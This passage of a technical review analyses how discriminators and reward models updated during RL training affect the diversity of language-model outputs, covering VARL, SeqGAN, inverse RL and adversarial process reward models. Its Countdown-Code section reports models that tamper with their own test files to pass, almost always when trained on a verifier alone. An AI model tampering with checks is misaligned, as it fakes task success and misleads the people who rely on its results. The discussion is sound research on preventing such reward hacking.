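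**Small policy steps.** Suppose the policy's log-odds move only a fifth of the way to the new target in each round. At β = 0.1, A's share then falls from 90% to 69%, then 56%, then 52%, with no swings. A smaller β requires smaller steps. The policy can move up to 57% of the way at β = 0.1, but only about 0.8% at β = 0.001.

Damani and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 for story writing and no KL penalty for their other two tasks. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one update per batch of samples, so any stability must have come mostly from these small steps and from how they trained the discriminator.

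Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, measured by KL divergence. They say they do this because the gradient is noisy, but the limit should also reduce overshooting. Unlike a penalty for leaving the reference model, it doesn't change where training ends. A policy held close only to its previous version stops moving when all answers have the same score, which happens only when it matches the corpus.

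The same trade-off between anchor and step size appears in Goodfellow's game, in which one player changes x to lower xy and the other changes y to raise it. With a step size η, the players spiral outwards. If each player's loss also includes a penalty of τ/2 times the square of its own variable, they spiral inwards when η is below 2τ/(1 + τ²), which is about 0.02 for τ = 0.01.

A discriminator trained only on recent outputs forgets what the policy overproduced earlier. Damani and colleagues take half of its generated examples from the most recent outputs and half at random from all the policy's outputs so far that passed the verifier. In the two-answer example, once the old samples average out to an even split, including them halves the discriminator's reaction to any imbalance, which lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125. At β = 0.1 the policy would still swing, but between about 13% and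 87% instead of 0.1% and 99.9%. If the old samples contain too much A, the discriminator keeps giving A lower scores for some time after the policy has stopped overproducing it.

Papers give conflicting advice on how much to train the scorer. Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only while its accuracy is below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the policy. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* got its best results by training the scorer ten times as much as the policy.

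The two scorers learn different things, which may explain the difference. The 2018 paper trains a reward R to give higher scores to corpus texts and lower scores to texts drawn from the distribution R defines, which is proportional to exp(R). It approximates that distribution by reweighting the generator's texts. When this training succeeds, exp(R) is proportional to each text's share of the corpus, however often the generator produces that text. If the corpus contains A and B equally, they get the same reward whether the policy produces them 50/50 or 90/10, so the reward doesn't make the policy swing between them. The paper then adds an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, which makes the corpus distribution the policy's target.

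The weight matters because a weight of 0.1 would sharpen a 60/40 corpus to 98% A, just as it does a 60/40 split among raters. A discriminator avoids this because its preference for A disappears once the policy gives A 60% of the time, but it then gives the policy no further signal. *f-IRL* (2020) notes that an optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere at the end of training, so adversarial training never recovers a reward function. If a developer froze that discriminator and kept training with a KL penalty, the policy would drift back towards the reference model.

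### When the corpus is narrow

A discriminator pulls the policy towards the corpus, whether or not the corpus is varied. Suppose the corpus is 95% A and 5% B, and the policy outputs each equally often. A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.09, so training removes most of the policy's variety.

The corpora in *Right in the Right Way* show how narrowness can arise. The stories come from a Reddit forum, but Damani and colleagues kept only those with high comment scores, which probably favours some styles over others. Another task is a puzzle that a model can solve honestly or by tampering with the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for it, and 10% of them tamper with the test, so a policy that matched them exactly would do the same in 10% of its answers.

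A corpus can also be narrow because it is small. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of recordings leaves out most of what an expert might do, and that a policy matching the recordings exactly would never do any of it. The problem is acute for language models, since Damani and colleagues have only one human answer per prompt. If that answer were treated as the full range of human answers, the best discriminator for the prompt would accept it and reject everything else. A discriminator that overfits a small pool of samples comes close to doing this.

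In practice a discriminator generalises across prompts, and developers can limit what it sees. For stories, VARL's discriminator reads only a short description of the plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues report that when a discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length, and story length then swung widely during training. But a discriminator that reads descriptions can detect a loss of variety only in the features they record. If two stories with different wording get the same description, it can't detect that the policy has stopped writing one of them.

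With one human answer per prompt, the discriminator also can't detect a loss of per-prompt diversity. Suppose 10% of the human stories are ominous. A policy could write an ominous story for one prompt in ten and always give the same story to the same prompt. Its mix of tones across prompts would match the corpus, so the discriminator would have no basis for scoring it lower, even though a user who asked twice would get the same story. Judging several answers to one prompt together, much as a packed discriminator judges several images together, would expose the repetition, but only if the corpus also had several human answers to that prompt.

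## Experiments with reward models and discriminators updated during training

In theory, a discriminator updated throughout training should move the policy towards the discriminator's corpus, provided that the discriminator stays accurate and the policy changes in small steps. In practice, the discriminator learns from limited samples and the policy's updates are noisy. Researchers have trained text generators with such discriminators since 2016, first using small recurrent networks and later pretrained language models.

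### Text GANs

An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score at each image. The score has no such slope for text, because a word can't change by a small amount. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement learning policy and using the discriminator's score for a finished text as the reward. To give feedback on a single word, it completes the text several times from that point and averages the completed texts' scores. *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives this reward as D, the discriminator's probability that the text is real. VARL later combined the same reward with a verifier's result.

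*Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares SeqGAN with its own method, which combines a learned reward with an entropy bonus. In one test, a recurrent network with random weights, the *oracle*, generates 10,000 training sequences in an artificial language. The oracle scores each model's sequences by their negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. For sequences of 20 tokens, a model trained by maximum likelihood (ordinary next-token prediction) scored 9.04, SeqGAN 8.74 and the new method 6.91. The oracle's own sequences scored 5.75.

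This test can't detect a loss of modes. The reverse KL from the generator to the oracle equals the negative log-likelihood minus the generator's entropy, and the test leaves out the entropy. A generator that always wrote the oracle's most likely sequence would score better than the oracle's own samples.

The paper therefore adds two measures for real text, both built on BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts:

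- **Forward BLEU** compares generated texts with human ones from a test set. It is high when the generator writes plausible phrases.
- **Backward BLEU** compares the human texts with the generated ones. It is high when the generator covers the phrases that people use.

The researchers trained the models on 80,000 image captions. The BLEU scores in the table use sequences of up to four words. The researchers also showed 20 sentences from each model to 20 people, who judged whether each was real. LeakGAN, another text GAN, gives its generator information from inside the discriminator.

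| | Forward BLEU | Backward BLEU | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.498 | 0.551 | 21% |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 45% |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 54% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.586 | 0.660 | 55% |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 73% |

SeqGAN begins with maximum-likelihood training, so the first two rows roughly show what its adversarial stage changed. People found its captions much more convincing, but they covered less of the human test set. The loss is larger for sequences of up to two words, where backward BLEU fell from 0.801 to 0.682. It also fell on a set of film reviews, from 0.672 to 0.615. SeqGAN's discriminator keeps learning throughout, so updating a scorer evidently doesn't guarantee that outputs stay varied.

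LeakGAN's forward BLEU is higher than that of real captions, which the paper suggests is a sign of mode collapse. A generator that repeats common phrases can look more typical than human writing. But LeakGAN's backward BLEU matches the maximum-likelihood model's, so the evidence of collapse is weaker for LeakGAN than for SeqGAN. Backward BLEU also depends on quality as well as diversity, since garbled captions contain few human phrases however varied they are.

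The inverse reinforcement learning method scored higher than maximum likelihood on both forward and backward BLEU. Its backward BLEU was slightly higher than that of real captions, perhaps because the score depends mostly on common phrases. The paper attributes the variety to the entropy bonus but doesn't test the same reward without it. The learned reward also differs from SeqGAN's in that it scores every word as the model writes it and doesn't depend on how often the generator produces a text.

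Another weakness is that the comparison tests each model at only one sampling setting. Lowering a maximum-likelihood model's *temperature* shifts probability towards the most likely words, which makes its text safer and less varied. A fair comparison would vary each model's temperature and plot quality against diversity. If the maximum-likelihood curve passed through or above SeqGAN's point, adversarial training would have given no improvement over adjusting the temperature.

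### VARL

VARL starts from pretrained models and rewards an answer with the discriminator's score only if the answer passes a verifier. Damani and colleagues compared it with SFT on the human examples, reinforcement learning (RL) on the verifier's result alone, and training on the discriminator's score alone. The RL methods use GRPO with groups of eight answers.

**Bug fixing.** The data consist of 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A fix passes if the repaired program passes every test. The researchers also counted the tokens each fix inserts or deletes, since people usually change as little as possible. The discriminator reads the problem, the faulty program and the fixed program, but not the model's reasoning.

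**Story writing.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first went through supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 human stories from Reddit. There is no objective test for a good story, so the verifier is another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which passes a story if it rates it above the human story for the same prompt. The verifier-only baseline was therefore trained on a frozen preference judge, much like classic RLHF. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final stories with a different prompt, which limits the benefit of learning Gemini's quirks.

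The researchers measured variety by having GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, including genre, tone, tense, pacing and type of ending. They then averaged two measures over the features. *Feature entropy* is the entropy of the labels, which is high when a method uses many categories. The *distance to human stories* is the total variation distance between the method's labels and those of human stories, meaning the share of labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

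| | Bug fixing: tests | Bug fixing: size of edits | Stories: win rate | Stories: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Little gain | Small | Fell | Further from human stories |
| Verifier only | High, like VARL | Very large | Highest, just above VARL | Lowest entropy, furthest from human stories |
| Discriminator only | No gain | Small | Slight gain | Close to human stories |
| VARL | From 50% to 65% | Close to human fixes | From 2% to 22% | Variety kept, close to human stories |

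The verifier-only model often rewrote whole programs, despite being instructed not to. In one example, a program stored the result of Python's `sort()`, which returns `None`, and used the wrong operator for powers. The SFT model corrected only the operator. VARL corrected both mistakes and left most of the program unchanged. The verifier-only model wrote a new program that was incorrect.

The bug-fixing results concern style more than diversity, because a policy could match the sizes of human edits while always choosing the same kind of repair. The stories are a better test of variety. More than half of the verifier-only model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories had overwritten prose, compared with almost none from any other method.

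Adding a discriminator that was updated during training avoided most of this narrowing but slightly lowered the win rate. This is the most direct evidence that such a scorer can preserve variety when a model is trained with a frozen preference judge. GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story to VARL's in about four out of five comparisons.

We can't tell from this experiment why training against the frozen judge narrowed the stories. The judge, Gemini, may favor ominous, ornate prose, in which case the target distribution was narrow. Or it may have accepted many kinds of story, and training may have amplified the kind that won first. Measuring the tone of the SFT model's winning stories before any RL would help distinguish these explanations.

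### What the story scores can miss

The feature scores treat each feature separately. Suppose half of a model's stories are ominous and half lighthearted, and half of all its stories end in a twist. The model writes two kinds of story if every ominous story has a twist and no lighthearted one does, but four if tone and ending vary independently. Feature entropy and the distance to human stories are the same in both cases.

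The test set has 200 prompts, so the 200 labelled stories are probably one per prompt. Such scores measure diversity across prompts, so they wouldn't show whether a model repeats itself when given the same prompt. VARL's discriminator can't detect this repetition either, as the previous section explained.

The evaluation also overlaps with the descriptions given to the discriminator. Those descriptions cover plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the 15 evaluated features include tone, descriptiveness, plot structure, originality and coherence. The descriptions don't cover tense or the narrator's point of view, so separate scores for those features would show whether the effect extends beyond what the descriptions cover.

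In an ablation, training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human ones but barely raised their win rate. In bug fixing, it kept the edits small without making the programs more accurate. Damani and colleagues suggest that human examples show style directly but show only implicitly whether a fix is correct. The story result also shows that VARL's stories did not get their variety from the verifier.

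SFT on the same human stories produced text that was further from them. The researchers attribute this to small errors that build up as the model writes, because SFT never trains the model on its own text. In their sample SFT story, characters' eyes widen four times and the hero's heart swells with joy three times. A discriminator judges the policy's own texts, so it can penalise such repetition.

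### Tampering with a test

In the third experiment, Countdown-Code, a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass by changing the test. 10% of the demonstrations do this. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the same four kinds of training and measured how often it passed its own version of the test but failed the original.

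With the verifier alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and tampered almost every time. VARL raised the share of problems solved honestly from 20% to 60%, with tampering in about 1% of answers. The tampering rate rose around step 30 of training, then fell back to almost zero. The researchers hypothesise that tampering became common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as a sign of the model's own answers. A frozen reward lacks this feedback and would have kept rewarding the tampering.

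However, the final tampering rate of 1% is well below the 10% in the demonstrations, so VARL nearly lost one of the corpus's modes, although an unwanted one. In theory, VARL should, if anything, tamper more often than the demonstrations do, because tampering is easy and passes the verifier every time. At VARL's final rates, an optimal discriminator trained only on recent passing answers would score a tampered answer at about 0.86 and an honest one at about 0.48, which should make tampering more common again.

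Tampering may have stayed rare for at least two reasons. First, if 1% of answers are tampered, about 92% of groups of eight contain no tampered answer, so the policy is seldom trained on the reward for tampering. Second, half of the discriminator's generated examples are stored answers, including some from around step 30. If a fifth of the stored answers were tampered, the discriminator would give tampered and honest answers about the same score, and training would not push the policy back to 10%. These explanations rest on calculations from the method's description, not on measurements. They suggest that a policy might also fail to recover a rare but desirable kind of answer.

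### KL penalties compared with a discriminator

One way to keep a model's outputs human-like without a discriminator is to fine-tune it on human examples and then add a KL penalty during RL. Damani and colleagues tried this with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In story writing, a stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones but reduced their win rate, and none of the penalised models came as close to human stories as VARL did. In Countdown-Code, the tampering rate stayed above 96% at all three settings.

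The researchers explain that KL works on tokens, while style and tampering are properties of the whole answer. That isn't quite right, because the penalty's expected token-by-token terms add up to the KL between distributions over whole answers. A simpler explanation is that the penalty is too small. If the starting model tampers in 10% of its answers to a problem, a policy that always tampers can have a KL of only ln 10, or 2.3. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1.

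Honest and tampered solutions both earn a reward of 1, so the exact optimum of the penalised objective keeps the starting model's ratio between them on each problem. Tampering would still dominate on problems that the model almost never solves honestly. But the SFT model rarely tampered, so a tampering rate above 96% probably reflects the training path as well as the objective, as in the one-or-two experiment.

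The story results also suggest that the trained policy did not reach the exact solution of its training objective. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.01, that solution multiplies the odds of a winning story by e^100, so almost every story should win. In practice, raising β to 0.01 already reduced the number of wins.

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the verifier's result instead of multiplying the two. This made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits raise the discriminator's score either way. Adding worked worse in Countdown-Code, because a tampered answer that the discriminator recognises still earns about 1 for passing the test, while an honest failure earns only its discriminator score, which is at most 1. When the two are multiplied, the tampered answer earns almost nothing.

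### Keeping adversarial training stable

To keep training stable, VARL combines the old samples and the accuracy threshold described in the previous section with two other measures:

- **A warm-up.** The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps, so the policy never optimises against an untrained scorer.
- **Only verified outputs.** The discriminator trains on answers that passed the verifier. Otherwise it could tell people from the model by spotting errors, which the verifier already handles.

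The researchers didn't test the four measures one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. The accuracy threshold deliberately keeps the discriminator worse than optimal, so the result about divergences holds only roughly. When the researchers gave the discriminator full stories instead of descriptions, the verifier's rewards fell and the swings in length mentioned earlier appeared. They say that engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not remove it.

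The runs were short, since one pass through 25,000 story prompts at 128 prompts per step takes about 195 small steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether the policy would stay near the human distribution or start to oscillate if training continued much longer.

The comparison also lacks a frozen discriminator, because every method that used a discriminator kept updating it. The gain in variety could come from comparing stories with human ones, rather than from updating the discriminator. The rise and fall of tampering in Countdown-Code is the best sign that updating matters, since the discriminator seems to have responded to a habit that appeared during training. Freezing the discriminator after the warm-up and continuing to train the policy would test whether the updates are needed for the gain in variety.

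### A discriminator that compares several texts

*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator that receives several texts at once. Argument mining means finding the claims and premises in a text and the links between them. Annotated examples are scarce (one standard data set has only 289 training essays), so the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write more.

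For each human-annotated text, the generator writes three synthetic ones. The discriminator, also based on Qwen3-8B, sees all four in random order and estimates which one is real. The generator's reward is −log of the probability that the discriminator gives to the real text, up to a cap, so it is highest when that probability is low. After the generator trains, the discriminator trains on the generator's new texts. The cycle runs three times.

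A discriminator like this could penalise repetition, much as packing does in image GANs. If the three synthetic texts were near-copies of one another, the real one would stand out and the generator would get a low reward. But the formulas give all three synthetic texts the same discriminator reward. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if the three texts form one group, the shared reward cancels out and the generator learns only from the other part of the reward, a penalty for copying. The training code may form its groups differently, and the results suggest that some useful signal from the discriminator did reach the generator.

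Zhang and colleagues added the copying penalty after early trials in which the generator made shallow changes to the real text or reused its wording. The penalty measures the overlap in wording with the source text and applies only above a threshold. Copied text passes a discriminator easily because it looks real, so a discriminator's approval doesn't imply that the generator's output is varied.

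The researchers tested the synthetic texts by training argument-mining systems on them. The table shows the average of three F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for one of these systems when trained on each full data set with and without synthetic texts.

| | AAEC | AbstRCT | CDCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 71.6 | 56.9 | 60.6 |
| Plus texts from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 70.5 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
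| Plus texts from prompting GPT-4o (best mix) | 73.4 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Plus texts from adversarial training | 75.9 | 61.7 | 64.5 |

Texts from ordinary fine-tuning made the system worse, while those from adversarial training improved it on all three data sets. This is indirect evidence of variety, since near-copies of existing examples would probably have added little. But better annotations would produce the same gain, and the researchers credit both quality and diversity, which the scores alone can't separate.

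### Discriminators without a verifier

Damani and colleagues describe several recent methods that use a discriminator in place of a verifier. GAD trains a model to imitate a proprietary model using only that model's text, with a discriminator to tell their outputs apart. RARO trains a reasoning model and a critic against each other, using expert demonstrations. A method by Liu and colleagues is closer to VARL because it combines a discriminator that keeps learning with a reward for correct answers, but its discriminator judges whether each reasoning step is sound rather than whether the answer resembles the demonstrations.

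These designs give different reasons to expect variety. In GAD, the teacher's texts serve as the corpus, so a student that perfectly imitates a chatbot with narrow output will have equally narrow output. A scorer that judges only whether a step is sound should behave more like a verifier than a GAN discriminator.

### An adversary for a process reward model

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* updates a reward model without comparing the policy to a corpus. A generator turns correct steps of a mathematical solution into subtle errors, and the reward model learns to catch them. Both networks are based on Llama-3.1-8B, and they take turns training for five updates each. Half of the solution steps used to train the reward model are correct ones from reference solutions. The other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. Including earlier versions serves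 the same purpose as VARL's store of old samples.

The main experiments measure accuracy. A separate model, the solver, writes up to five versions of each step, and the reward model guides the choice among them. Across four solvers and five sets of mathematics problems, the paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier reward model, but a plain average of the scores in its main table gives about 2.3 points. The improvement is fairly consistent, but accuracy does not measure how varied the correct solutions were.

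The paper also used the finished reward model to train a policy. It trained Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems with one of three rewards, then tested it on benchmarks including MATH500, which resembles the training data, and JEEBench, which doesn't.

| Reward for the policy | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Earlier process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
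| Adversarially trained reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

The reward model apparently stayed fixed while Gemma trained. It had been trained earlier against a separate network that wrote errors. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model with fewer blind spots trains a policy better, but it doesn't test what happens when the reward model is updated alongside the policy. The argument about diversity under a fixed reward model still applies to Gemma.

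The paper's proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse guarantees only that probabilities stay above zero, which would be true even with the 10^43 ratio mentioned earlier. The guarantee is just as weak for the paper's own generator. With the weights on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus both at 0.01, an error that always fools the reward model is about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, times as likely under the exact solution as an equally natural error that never does. The paper acknowledges, in a remark on the proof, that a small penalty concentrates the policy on the best actions.

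An ablation offers better evidence that the regularisation matters. With both the entropy bonus and the optimiser designed to stop the two networks from cycling, solutions guided by the reward model had an average accuracy of 85.2% over three test sets. Accuracy fell to 80.9% without the bonus, 79.2% without the optimiser and 78.4% without either. The entropy bonus may have helped by keeping the generator's errors varied, since the reward model would learn little from seeing the same few errors repeatedly. It could also have helped by making training more stable. Counting the types of error that the generator wrote with and without the bonus would distinguish these explanations.

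### Retraining preference reward models

Bukharin and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a reward model that scores whole answers, searching for answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that their generator is static, whereas its own generator and reward model evolve together. The paper's ARM baseline also searches for such disagreement.

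ARM guided solvers less well than the paper's method. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, average accuracy was 76.1% with ARM and 83.0% with the paper's method. With Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 59.9% and 85.2%, and ARM was barely better than sampling five solutions and taking the most common answer, which scored 58.4%. These results are a poor guide to ARM's value for open-ended answers because they measure accuracy in mathematics, which the original ARM method was not designed for. They also don't show whether training against unusual answers makes a policy less varied.

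SeqGAN and VARL update a discriminator that compares texts with a corpus, and the process reward model learns from errors labelled by a program. None of these experiments tests the most natural extension of classic RLHF, in which people compare the policy's latest answers and the reward model trains on their choices before the policy continues. According to the calculation in the previous section, this would remove false peaks in the reward, but the policy would sharpen a 60/40 split among raters as much as before.

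The online DPO experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues gives a partial hint. Its scoring rule stayed fixed, and training on newly sampled answers did not by itself keep the outputs from becoming less diverse. To learn what new human judgements add, a researcher would need to train several copies of one policy with the same β, retrain the reward model on new judgements for some copies and freeze it for the rest, and sample many answers to each prompt after every round.
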